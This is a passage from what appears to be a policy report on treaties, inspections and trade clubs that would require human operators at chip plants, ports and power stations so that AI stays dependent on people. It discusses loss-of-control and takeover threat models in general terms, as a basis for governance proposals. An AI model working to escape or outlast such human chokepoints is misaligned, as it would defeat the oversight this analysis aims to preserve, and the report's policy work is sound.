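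Managed access is a compromise in which the host may hide sensitive things as long as inspectors can still answer their question, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules, described earlier. The host also usually gets notice, which matters more when checking staffing than when looking for weapons. Under that convention, a country can take up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive before letting them into a suspected site. Chemicals and radioactive material may leave traces that outlast such a delay. In 2019 and 2020 the IAEA found uranium particles at undeclared sites in Iran, which it says Iran had tried to sanitise. It later concluded that the sites had belonged to a nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. An operator's absence leaves no such trace, so four days' notice makes an inspection useless for finding out whether people are normally at work, though it is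 tolerable in a search for forbidden machinery that would take weeks to remove.

Hosts can also misuse the right to reject inspectors. Iran has barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors. After the attacks on its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. By November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, but full inspections had not resumed, according to the IAEA (2025). A staffing agreement could let each country reject a few inspectors by name but treat repeated refusals as a violation.

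Random sampling can reduce how much foreign inspectors need to see. Suppose a port has 30 cranes, each with a sealed control cabinet, and inspectors may open five chosen at random while the other 25 stay closed. If the port has secretly rewired three cranes, the inspectors have a 43% chance of opening at least one of those cabinets. If it has rewired 15, the chance is 98%. A port would have to convert many cranes to work without people, so a small sample is likely to catch it if the inspectors can recognise the change.

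## International conventions and current diplomacy on human control

No treaty yet requires people to run a port, a power station or a chip plant, and foreign inspectors would need an agreement to enter one. Governments have previously made international rules about human control of cars and aircraft. They loosened the rule for cars once machines could drive, but the rule for airliners has held so far.

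### The driver in the Vienna Convention

Article 8 of the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must at all times be able to control the vehicle or guide the animals pulling it. This required human operation on every road in the member countries. In 1968 a car moving without a driver was out of control, and the convention was meant to make traffic rules similar enough for people to drive abroad, not to guard against machines.

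The members loosened the rule in two steps. An amendment in force since 2016 accepted systems that steer or brake by themselves, provided they met UN technical rules or the driver could override them or switch them off, but the car still needed a driver. Under Article 34bis, in force since July 2022, the requirement for a driver is "deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules, any applicable international ones, and national law on how such vehicles operate. The article applies only within the country whose rules the system meets.

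Article 8 therefore still requires a driver, but software can now be the driver. The members widened the definition of a driver instead of repealing the requirement or leaving the convention. The procedure made this easy, because an amendment takes effect unless at least a third of the members object within a year, and a government that does nothing counts as agreeing.

UN technical rules have moved the same way. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, first let a car keep its own lane on a motorway at up to 60 km/h, and since 2023 has allowed up to 130 km/h. Someone must sit in the driver's seat, and the car must check that this person is available. If the car signals the person to take over, it must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts to stop itself. Work on a further regulation, for vehicles that drive themselves without a person ready to take over, was due to finish in 2026.

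The United States and China, which have the most driverless taxis, never joined the 1968 convention. The United States belongs to an older 1949 convention that also requires a driver, but this hasn't stopped Waymo from running driverless taxis there. European governments could see the industry growing in countries the 1968 convention didn't bind. In 2021, a year before Article 34bis took effect, Germany passed a law allowing driverless vehicles on approved routes. The law kept a person in a reduced role, as a technical supervisor who can switch the vehicle off remotely.

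### Two pilots

The Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, also assumes a person at the controls. Article 8 forbids flying a pilotless aircraft over another member's territory without that country's special permission. The convention doesn't set the number of pilots an airliner needs, but national and regional rules nearly everywhere require two for large passenger jets.

Long-haul airliners of the early 1950s often carried a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer as well as pilots. Better equipment replaced the navigator and radio operator, and in 1981 an American presidential task force concluded that new airliners could fly safely without a flight engineer. Pilots' unions had fought to keep the flight engineer, much as the firemen's union had fought to keep firemen on diesel locomotives.

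Manufacturers and airlines then became interested in reducing the number of pilots. In 2021 Reuters reported that Airbus and Cathay Pacific were working on long-haul flights with one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rested. Long flights now carry a third or fourth pilot so that the crew can take turns sleeping. The new arrangement would let an airline use only two.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of flights on which one pilot rests while the other flies alone, and published it in 2025. The researchers concluded that, with today's cockpits, nobody could show that such flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. A pilot alone might fall ill or fall asleep without anyone noticing, and nobody would cross-check the pilot's actions. The resting pilot, if woken, would need time to think clearly. The controls would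 also be unattended whenever the pilot flying alone used the toilet. EASA shelved its plans for new rules and turned to research on cockpits that might compensate for these problems.

The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 shows how little time people can have to respond in an emergency. When the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, the captain was resting and took about a minute and a half to return to the cockpit. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes after he got back, killing 228 people. Two pilots had been at the controls throughout, so having a second person there doesn't guarantee a rescue.

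### Why one rule gave way

Cost explains part of the difference. Suppose a second pilot costs an airline $240 an hour on a jet with 160 passengers. Removing that pilot saves $1.50 per passenger per hour. A taxi driver who costs $30 an hour usually carries one customer at a time, so removing the driver can save that customer most of the fare.

The burden of proof also fell on different people. An airline that wants to fly with one pilot has to persuade a regulator that this is as safe as flying with two, and EASA's researchers found that nobody could. Under Article 34bis, each government sets its own test for a driverless car. Companies can also gather evidence gradually on roads, because an error by one test car seldom kills more than a few people, whereas a regulator who allowed an experiment on airliners would risk hundreds of lives at a time.

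Aircraft also cross borders. A flight from Paris to Tokyo passes over many countries, and an airline would struggle to use a one-pilot aircraft that some of them refused to admit. A driverless taxi can operate entirely within Phoenix. Ports and power stations also stay within one country, so a government can change the rule for its own sites without other countries' agreement.

The aviation rule is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the dispute, like the one over American train crews, is about whether to require a second crew member. The car rule, which concerned the only person in the vehicle, is the closer precedent for a mandate meant to keep AI dependent on people, and it lasted only until the technology worked.

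### What governments have agreed since 2024

Since 2024, governments have often declared that people should stay in control of AI. Most of these declarations concern weapons or AI companies, and none requires cranes to have human operators.

| Agreement or talks | Binding? | Who it covers | Civilian infrastructure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | No | US and China | No |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | No | US and China | Only as a possible subject |
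| Understanding on military AI, November 2026 | No | US and China | No |
| Call for human control, September 2026 | No | 20 countries and the EU | Not specifically |
| Manchester Compact | No agreed text yet | G20 members, if they accept it | Not staffing |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Only if they produce a treaty | States that ratify it | No |

The most precise diplomatic statement on human control concerns nuclear weapons. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. Both governments included the sentence in their written accounts of the meeting, so each can quote the other's text. The statement provides for no inspections or penalties, and it didn't require either government to change its practice, since both already left that decision to people.

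Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. They include a China-US AI Dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with a meeting planned for November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety…* (2026) also reports the incident channel and faster work on military crisis communications. These are promises to talk, but a staffing agreement would need a similar channel so that, if satellite pictures showed a chip plant's car park empty for a month, one country could ask the other about it before assuming the worst.

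After the November talks in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made a bigger claim with less documentation behind it. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes several versions of this claim from the interview. In one, people must be involved in "any military decisions", while in another, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target would break the first version but perhaps not the second.

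China's written account doesn't contain either version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's own view, but it records a joint agreement to draw up an action plan for relations between the two countries. No written statement from the talks appears to include the military understanding. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

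In September, 20 countries and the European Union called for stronger cooperation on advanced AI, meaningful human oversight of it, and talks about an international institution that could set common standards (El Khyat, 2026, *World leaders want AI to remain under human control*). The supporters include Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Singapore is one of the countries most likely to leave a staffing agreement early, and Abu Dhabi already has driverless taxis. Both could back the call without changing anything at their ports or on their roads, so their support is little evidence of whether they would accept a mandate.

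Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to secure a firmer agreement there, called the "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should report risks and incidents openly; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

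The guardrails apply mostly to the companies that build AI, so a port could buy a model that met all four and still dismiss its crane operators. The same announcement also covers power, water and data centres, but through a British cyber security bill that would require operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would not set staffing levels. Even if every G20 member accepted the compact, no court would enforce it, because G20 agreements are political commitments.

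The UN talks on autonomous weapons are the only ones in the table that could produce binding law. They take place under a 1980 convention on inhumane weapons with about 130 members, including the United States, China and Russia. Since 2023 a group of experts has had the job of drafting elements of an agreement in time for a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so one objection can block a text. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly backed further talks by 166 votes to three, with Russia voting against. The United States voted against a similar resolution in 2025.

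The review conference does not appear to have produced a treaty. A new protocol would in any case bind only the states that ratified it. The draft concerns human judgement and control over the use of force, so it would not stop a navy from running its dockyard without people.

The voluntary code for autonomous ships comes closer to covering civilian infrastructure than any of these, but it sets out how owners can run a ship without a crew and does not prohibit them from doing so.

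### What earlier agreements had in common

The 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests shows what helps rivals agree. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated it, and each could detect the others' explosions in the atmosphere from far away. They gave up little by signing, since they could go on testing underground. They left underground tests out partly because they couldn't agree on inspections. They were also frightened, because fallout was turning up in children's milk teeth and the Cuban missile crisis had ended only months before. France and China refused to sign, but the treaty still stopped most tests in the open air.

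The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 lacked one of these conditions. It has no inspections, and a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory. After signing, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people.

A worldwide mandate covering ports, power stations and transport would do badly on the first condition because well over a hundred countries would have to join, and the small ones would gain the most by leaving. A rule for advanced chip plants would do much better because Taiwan, South Korea and the United States make nearly all of the most advanced chips. China is trying to catch up, and one company in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest patterns.

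Violations would be moderately visible. A chip plant is too big to hide, but satellite images can't show whether it still depends on the people inside, so the parties would need on-site tests. Complying would require little change for now, because these plants can't run without people.

Shared fear is the condition most in doubt. Xi and Burnham both speak of keeping AI under human control, but a government can mean this and still think its own automated ports are harmless. In the earlier two-country game, the limit held only if both governments took the danger seriously. So far their statements are about AI models and weapons. Neither Washington nor Beijing has said publicly that it fears AI that no longer needs human workers.

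### The optimistic case

In 2023 the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, joined Britain, the EU and 25 other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which called for a global approach to AI's opportunities and risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, reported that China's AI community had since grown more worried about catastrophic risks, and that Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had both called for measures to prevent a loss of human control. American and Chinese experts are also still working together. For example, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* sets out an American and a Chinese author's views on steps the two countries could take on AI in national security.

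Rivals can also make deals while they disagree on other major issues. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reports that, on the day of the Shenzhen talks, the three leaders announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks despite their divisions over Ukraine, Iran and trade.

Middle powers might help move an agreement forward. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, describes a growing recognition among them that they need to cooperate. If they agreed on a text among themselves, the United States and China would at least have something to join. Several countries in the chip supply chain, including the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, are middle powers, so their cooperation would matter more here than in an agreement about AI models.

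A staffing agreement also avoids one of the main obstacles to other AI treaties. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, Chatham House, 2026) reports that China objects to verification that would give outsiders access to confidential training processes and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). An inspector doesn't need to see any model to check that a production line stops when its operators withhold approval. China would still have reasons to keep foreigners out of its chip plants, but it has accepted foreign inspectors at chemical plants and some civilian nuclear sites.

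### The sceptical case

Washington doesn't want international rules on AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, on the same day Xi asked for cooperation. In the interview about military AI, Bessent insisted that American labs must keep their lead over China. A government can support human control of missiles while wanting machines to run everything that makes the country richer.

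Wilkinson and colleagues argue that this attitude arises because the United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and has no reason to bind them by treaty when it could regulate them itself. This reasoning holds for most AI rules but less well for rules on self-sufficient AI. If China automated its whole supply chain, the danger would reach the United States however strict American law was, and only an international agreement could prevent that.

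Relations between the United States and China could also sour before a treaty is drafted. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' doubts that the present goodwill will survive new American curbs on AI chips, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington. A treaty on chip plants would be especially difficult to negotiate because it would require China to accept limits on an industry that the United States is already trying to hold back. Beijing might reasonably suspect that the staffing rule was another export control.

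Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can use the G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but only with the support of the United States and China. Both countries are members of the G20, but its need for consensus is a drawback. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a similar problem at the UN, where negotiators tend to weaken a text to make it acceptable to everyone. A compact reached this way might contain the four guardrails in vaguer words.

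### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that rapid progress may be possible only after an AI crisis makes inaction unacceptable. One crisis they consider is a chain of failures in AI-controlled power grids or transport. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to binding nuclear safety conventions that the Cold War had blocked, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter international rules for banks. Because the chance to act after a crisis passes quickly as attention moves on, Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to have treaty texts, agreed red lines and private lines of communication ready before one happens.

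The response to Chernobyl supports the case for preparing rules before a crisis. Governments adopted two conventions in September 1986, five months after the explosion. They could move that fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published guidelines on the same subjects. Chatham House draws the same lesson from other crises, saying they tend to speed up existing mechanisms rather than create new ones.

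But those two conventions only required countries to report accidents that might affect others and to arrange help. A 1994 treaty went on to require countries to run their reactors safely, but it relies on members reviewing each other's reports and has no penalties. A disaster that spread radiation across Europe led only to these mild rules, so a blackout caused by faulty AI might lead to little more than a duty to report blackouts.

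The crisis also has to make people want more human control. After a blackout caused by AI, voters might well demand people in control rooms. After a collision caused by a tired crane operator, or a strike that emptied the shops, they might demand fewer people instead. In wartime, governments tend to suspend staffing rules. If AI openly turned against people, the case for chokepoints would be indisputable, but the chokepoints would need to be in place already.

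The sceptics are probably right that a binding treaty covering many kinds of infrastructure won't be agreed in the next few years. Another one-sentence statement like the one on nuclear weapons is much more plausible, because neither government would have to give up much. Washington and Beijing could affirm that people will keep control over the production of advanced chips and the power supply to large data centres. This wouldn't bind anyone, but it would extend the principle of human control to civilian infrastructure for the first time and give the new AI dialogue something to work on.

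### A minimum treaty

Some of the wording already exists. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has proposed that Britain set red lines in critical infrastructure where nobody may use autonomous AI agents, and explain why people must control functions such as power supply and the nuclear deterrent. A treaty would have to be narrower to attract the United States and China. Power stations are too numerous for a first agreement, so this sketch covers only chip plants:

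> No plant that makes advanced chips may run unless a qualifying operator approves its work or renews its permission to run at least once an hour. Each party gives the others a list of these plants, including military ones, and reports a new plant as soon as it decides to build it. Each plant keeps working manual controls. Once a year, observers from another party watch part of each plant stop when its operators withhold approval. A party that wants to suspend these rules or leave must give 12 months' notice and follow them until the notice period ends. No party may count software as an operator, and no amendment takes effect until every party has ratified it.

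The treaty could start with the United States, China, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Taiwan is harder to include, because China would never sign a treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. Taiwan isn't a member of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the agency has inspected its reactors for decades under an arrangement that involves the United States. Chip inspectors could use a similar arrangement.

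Twelve months' notice is long for arms control. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required six. In the earlier timing example, a rival needed six months to respond to a conversion, so a year's notice would give it time to argue before responding. The clause does nothing about a country that cheats in secret or leaves without notice. The sketch includes no penalties for either, and any penalties would probably have to be trade measures.

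Ratification would be the hardest step in Washington, because a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Presidents often avoid this by making political agreements instead, as Barack Obama did over Iran's nuclear programme in 2015. Donald Trump left that agreement three years later without asking Congress. The Chinese government might therefore refuse to make concessions for an agreement the Senate had not approved.

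If the parties did sign, they would be banning something that none of them can yet do. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 did this successfully when it banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had stationed them there. The Vienna Convention's driver rule also demanded little of governments when they adopted it, but they rewrote it when it became burdensome. The Vienna procedure let them make software a legal driver by not replying to a letter from the UN. The sixth clause is meant to make such a change harder by requiring every parliament to vote for it, so a single refusal would keep people in the plants.

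## Trade clubs and import conditions

The chip-plant treaty sketched in the last section has no penalty for a country that breaks it or refuses to join. A trade club could supply one. In a trade club, a group of countries shares a standard and penalises imports from countries outside the group. Members would keep people in control of their chip plants, ports and power stations, and countries that didn't would have to pay to sell to members. A country that left would still save on wages, but it would lose part of what it earns from exports.

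### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, designed a club of this kind to reduce carbon emissions. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost while most of the benefit goes to other countries, so each prefers to let the others make the cuts. Members of Nordhaus's club would agree on a minimum price for emitting a ton of carbon dioxide and put a tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would be the same percentage for every product, because its purpose is to get countries to join.

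Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and calculated which of them would join the club out of self-interest. With no tariff, none would. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, nine regions join if the tariff is 1%, and nearly all join if it is 2%. At $50, only about three join at a 2% tariff, but 13 join at 6%. At $100, some regions stay out even at a 10% tariff.

In one example, the carbon price is $25, the other rich countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. With no tariff, it is $8.2 billion a year better off outside, where it benefits from other countries' cuts and makes few of its own. With a 4% tariff, it is $44.1 billion a year better off inside. Of this $52.3 billion difference, $15.6 billion comes from avoiding the harm of other countries' tariffs, and $36.7 billion comes from the tariffs it can charge countries still outside. About 70% of the incentive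 therefore depends on outsiders paying the tariff without imposing their own in return, as Nordhaus assumes.

The tariff costs an outsider the same whatever the carbon price, but joining costs more as the price rises, so the club with a $100 carbon price fails. A staffing club would face the same problem even if it never made its standard stricter. Joining would cost more as machines improved, so a tariff that was high enough in one decade would be too low in the next.

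### When an exporter would keep its people

Suppose a factory could save a fraction s of the value of its output by running without people. It sells a fraction x of its output to the club, which would charge t on those sales. If the factory can't pass the charge on to its customers and sells the same amount either way, keeping people pays when

t × x ≥ s

An exporter that sells everything to the club and would save 4% by automating will still automate if the charge is 3%, because it comes out 1% ahead. A 6% charge would leave it 2% worse off, so it keeps its people. But if only half of its output goes to the club, the 6% charge costs it 3% of its total output, and it automates. A 6% charge is enough only if the exporter sells at least two-thirds of its output to the club.

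An exporter with two factories could also keep people in one to supply the club and automate the other to supply everyone else. Nordhaus's tariff would prevent this because it applies to the whole country. Suppose a country could save $10 billion a year by automating all its infrastructure, and exports $200 billion of goods a year to the club. It would automate if the tariff were 3%, which would cost it $6 billion, but join the club if the tariff were 6%, which would cost it $12 billion. The higher tariff gives its government a reason to keep people even in power stations and data centres that export nothing. The drawback is that even a shoe factory full of workers has to pay the tariff if its government stays out.

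### The Montreal trade ban

The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, penalized non-members with trade bans, which are harsher than tariffs. Under *Article 4* (United Nations Environment Programme), members had to ban imports of the first group of controlled chemicals from non-members starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. Members also agreed to list products containing the chemicals and stop importing them from non-members. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it followed the treaty's limits.

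The ban was meant to bring countries into the treaty and to stop the industry from moving to those that stayed out. The negotiators later disagreed about which aim had mattered more, according to Duncan Brack, who has written about the treaty's trade measures. Every member of the United Nations has now joined, though financial help and substitutes for the chemicals also played a part.

The provision closest to a staffing rule never took effect. The protocol told members to consider banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. These included circuit boards, which electronics companies cleaned with an ozone-damaging solvent that left almost no trace on the finished board. In 1993, members concluded that such a ban wasn't feasible (listed by UNEP as Decision V/17).

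### Europe's carbon border charge

The European Union has since introduced a charge based on how companies make their goods. Importers of cement, fertilisers, iron and steel, aluminium, hydrogen and electricity have owed the charge since 1 January 2026 on the carbon emitted in production, at a price tied to the one European producers pay. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), the charge will phase in until 2034, and importers can deduct any carbon price paid abroad. A 50-tonne annual threshold exempts about 90% of importers but leaves 99% of the emissions covered. Importers don't have to settle their first bills until September 2027, according to ICAP, a forum of governments with carbon markets.

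Some exporters were affected during the trial period, when importers had to report emissions but did not yet owe any payment. The Commission cites a study of Indian steel companies by Gian Luca Vriz and colleagues, which found that prices fell by around 9% at the companies with the highest emissions, while cleaner companies raised theirs by 2 to 3%.

The Commission also credits the charge with encouraging other countries to price carbon. It lists Australia, Canada, Taiwan, Britain, Brazil and Türkiye among those exploring or introducing their own border measures. But the Commission is judging its own policy, and these countries may have had other reasons. India provides clearer evidence. Prokerala's *India must strengthen carbon markets as EU CBAM reshapes trade* (2026) reports that India has been asking the EU and Britain to recognise its carbon trading scheme.

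India also criticizes the charge. In October 2026 its trade minister, Piyush Goyal, warned that European rules could lead other countries to put up their own barriers, according to EconoTimes' *India’s Goyal Warns EU Steel Rules Could Spur Trade Retaliation* (2026). Goyal also objected to a separate 50% duty on steel imports above a quota. Euronews' *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India* (2026) describes growing opposition around the world.

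Russia has gone further and challenged the charge at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Russia called the policy "highly trade-restrictive and discriminatory", according to S&P Global's *Russia targets EU carbon policies in WTO showdown* (2025). On 25 September 2026, the WTO set up a panel to hear the case, according to Garg's *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO* (2026).

### Certifying what a product doesn't show

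Inspectors can't tell from a tonne of steel how much its production emitted, just as they can't tell from a container whether a person drove the crane that moved it. The EU has no authority over foreign steelworks, so it assigns emissions to each tonne of product according to how the plant made it. The plant can supply its own measurements, which an independent verifier has to check. Otherwise, the importer can use a default value.

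A staffing club could copy the default value by treating every product as coming from an unstaffed plant unless the exporter proved otherwise. The European trial suggests that exporters can produce data when they need to. In the first months, only about one in ten importers reported actual emissions. After the EU restricted the use of default values, the share of imports with actual figures rose to about half, and to over 90% for consignments above 1,000 tonnes. But the Commission acknowledged that it had yet to verify these figures properly.

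Staffing would be harder to verify than emissions. A blast furnace needs a certain amount of coal to make a tonne of iron, so a verifier can spot an implausible emissions claim from the fuel bills, but can't calculate whether a person could have stopped the furnace. To check that, the club would need surprise visits and tests in which operators withhold approval, and the exporter's government would have to let the inspectors in.

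Many of the services that matter most to AI never pass through customs. Nordhaus makes the same point about carbon. The United States exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates, so a charge on the carbon in its exports would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations. Computing crosses borders as data, so a club could instead forbid its banks and hospitals to buy it from uncertified data centres. That would affect companies that sell AI services, but not a company that used its data centre to develop better AI for itself.

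A club could try to apply its rules to power stations through the goods made with their electricity, such as aluminium. The EU is considering similarly extending its charge to the emissions from generating the electricity that aluminium and steel plants use. The paperwork grows with each step back through the supply chain, since an aluminium exporter would need evidence about every power station on its grid.

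Advanced chips are much easier to certify because so few plants make them. However, a charge may not hurt a supplier that customers can't replace. If Taiwan stayed outside the club and club members put a 6% charge on Taiwanese chips, the buyers would probably pay most of it.

### Trade law on production methods

WTO rules generally require members to treat all trading partners alike and not to favour domestic products over similar imports. Members also promise not to raise tariffs above agreed limits. Two identical chips count as similar products even if people ran one plant and software ran the other, so a charge on only one is open to challenge. Nordhaus's tariff is even more open to challenge because it penalises goods unrelated to the offence.

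WTO rules allow exceptions, and the United States once used one to defend a condition on how imports were produced. It had banned shrimp from countries that didn't require fishing boats to protect sea turtles, although the shrimp themselves looked the same either way. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges accepted that conserving turtles could justify such a ban, but ruled against the United States for applying it unfairly. The United States had negotiated seriously with some exporting countries but not with others, and had insisted on nearly the same methods it used at home. In 2001 the judges accepted a more flexible version of the ban.

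A staffing club would most likely appeal to the exception for measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". It would have to show that an unstaffed plant abroad endangered people, and that no measure less harmful to trade would protect them equally well. This would be harder than in the shrimp-turtle dispute, where turtles were already dying in nets, because nobody has yet died as a result of AI no longer needing people. Members would also have to follow the club's rule themselves. If they exempted their own military chip plants, an outsider could argue that the import charge was protectionist.

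Governments may also take action they consider necessary for their "essential security interests", but only in certain situations, such as war or another emergency in international relations. The United States holds that each government may decide for itself when this applies. WTO panels disagree, and in 2022 one rejected the American claim that security justified tariffs on steel and aluminium. A slow loss of human control over industry would be hard to present as an emergency before it was too late to act. Export controls fit the exception better, because it also covers trade in goods that supply armed forces.

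Trade law may not stop a determined government anyway. The WTO's appeal body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a country that loses a case can block the ruling by appealing, as the United States did after the steel decision. Some members have set up a substitute, which covers 61 members and 60% of world trade, according to *EU Statements as delivered at the regular DSB meeting of 21 April* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. But weak enforcement also means that the WTO can't protect the club from retaliation.

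Nordhaus would rather amend trade law than interpret its exceptions broadly. His amendment would allow the penalty tariff only for climate change and would forbid retaliation against it. He also warns that tying a treaty to trade puts decades of work against protectionism at risk, and says it should be done only if the benefits are clear. A staffing club would have trouble meeting that test today, because governments don't agree that the danger exists.

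### Controlling the machines instead

A club could also refuse to sell outsiders the things they need to automate. Under the Montreal Protocol, members agreed to discourage exports of technology for making the chemicals it controlled, and to stop subsidising or insuring those exports. A staffing club would restrict chips, chip-making tools and robots, or sell them only to plants that accepted inspections. An outsider couldn't just pay a charge and keep automating, and its conversion would take longer because it would have to make the machines itself.

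The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making tools to China since October 2022, but some of the chips still get there. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that lawmakers were particularly worried that Chinese companies could buy chips through intermediaries in Southeast Asia or use chips in other countries over the internet.

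The supply chain makes evasion difficult to trace. Deccan Chronicle's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026) explains that Nvidia sells its chips to computer manufacturers, which build them into machines and sell those to data centres and cloud companies. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Nvidia and the Justice Department were both investigating whether one customer, Singapore-based Megaspeed, had smuggled chips, and Nvidia had found no proof by the time of the hearing. Huang maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law.

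A government can also weaken its own controls. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren asking why the government had let Nvidia increase its profits at the expense of national security. A club that controlled robots would face the same pressure from robot makers.

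None of this shows that the controls have failed, because how many chips are smuggled matters more than whether any are. Bigger machines should also be harder to smuggle. A chip fits in a pocket, whereas one of the most advanced chip-printing machines fills about 40 freight containers and needs its manufacturer's engineers to keep it running. A port also needs its cranes on site, while computing power can be rented over the internet. Robots are harder to control, because a general-purpose robot could travel in an ordinary crate and its owner could download new skills for it later.

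Withholding robots would also put little pressure on China. It installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and Chinese companies made most of the ones it installed. China also makes most of the world's large port cranes, so it could restrict other countries' automation more easily than they could restrict its own. Withholding chip-making tools would put more pressure on China, at least for now. Over time, though, export controls push the target country to develop its own tools, and if it succeeds, the club can no longer use them to apply pressure.

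### Clubs without China or the United States

Under the joining condition, a small club has the most influence over exporters that sell much of their output to its members. An exporter that would save 4% by removing people from control, and that sells half its output to the club, will keep them if the charge is at least 8%. If it sells only a fifth there, the charge has to be 20%. A European club could therefore put real pressure on nearby countries that sell mostly to Europe. A club would help most where a voluntary agreement is weakest, because small exporters are likely to be among the first to leave such an agreement.

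The club would have much less influence over China or the United States, which have huge markets at home. If either stayed out, the club's factories would have to pay for human operators while competing in other countries with factories that didn't, because a border charge protects only sales inside the club. The country that stayed out could also retaliate, as China did in 2025 when it answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in many electronics and motors. Trade could then split into two blocs, with people in control in only one.

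A club that demands too much can have a similar result. In Nordhaus's model, at a moderate tariff, a club that demands a carbon price of $100 a ton leads to a lower average carbon price worldwide than one that demands $50. So many regions refuse to join that the remaining members buy too little from outsiders for the tariff to hurt them.

A divided market would harm a staffing club more than a climate club. The climate still benefits if only half the world cuts emissions, but a single country that automated the whole AI supply chain could undo a staffing club's work. Nordhaus leaves thresholds like this out of his model and notes that they would raise different problems.

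A club without China can therefore achieve its purpose only while China can't complete that supply chain alone. China still can't buy the Netherlands' most advanced chip-printing machines. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States all stayed in the club, they could keep one essential part of the chain under human control for some years. Once Chinese companies could make equivalent machines, the club would only divide the market.

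A club without the United States would be harder to build around chips. American companies design most AI chips and supply tools that every advanced chip plant needs, so the US government could stop production inside the club. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also depend on American military support and would be reluctant to penalise American goods. The club might cover ports and ordinary factories in and around Europe, but it would leave out most of what AI needs to sustain itself.

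Early members need some protection from paying for human operators while everyone else automates. The Montreal Protocol couldn't take effect until at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's use of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controlled, had joined. A chip club's rules could likewise take effect only once its members made most of the world's advanced chips and the tools for producing them.
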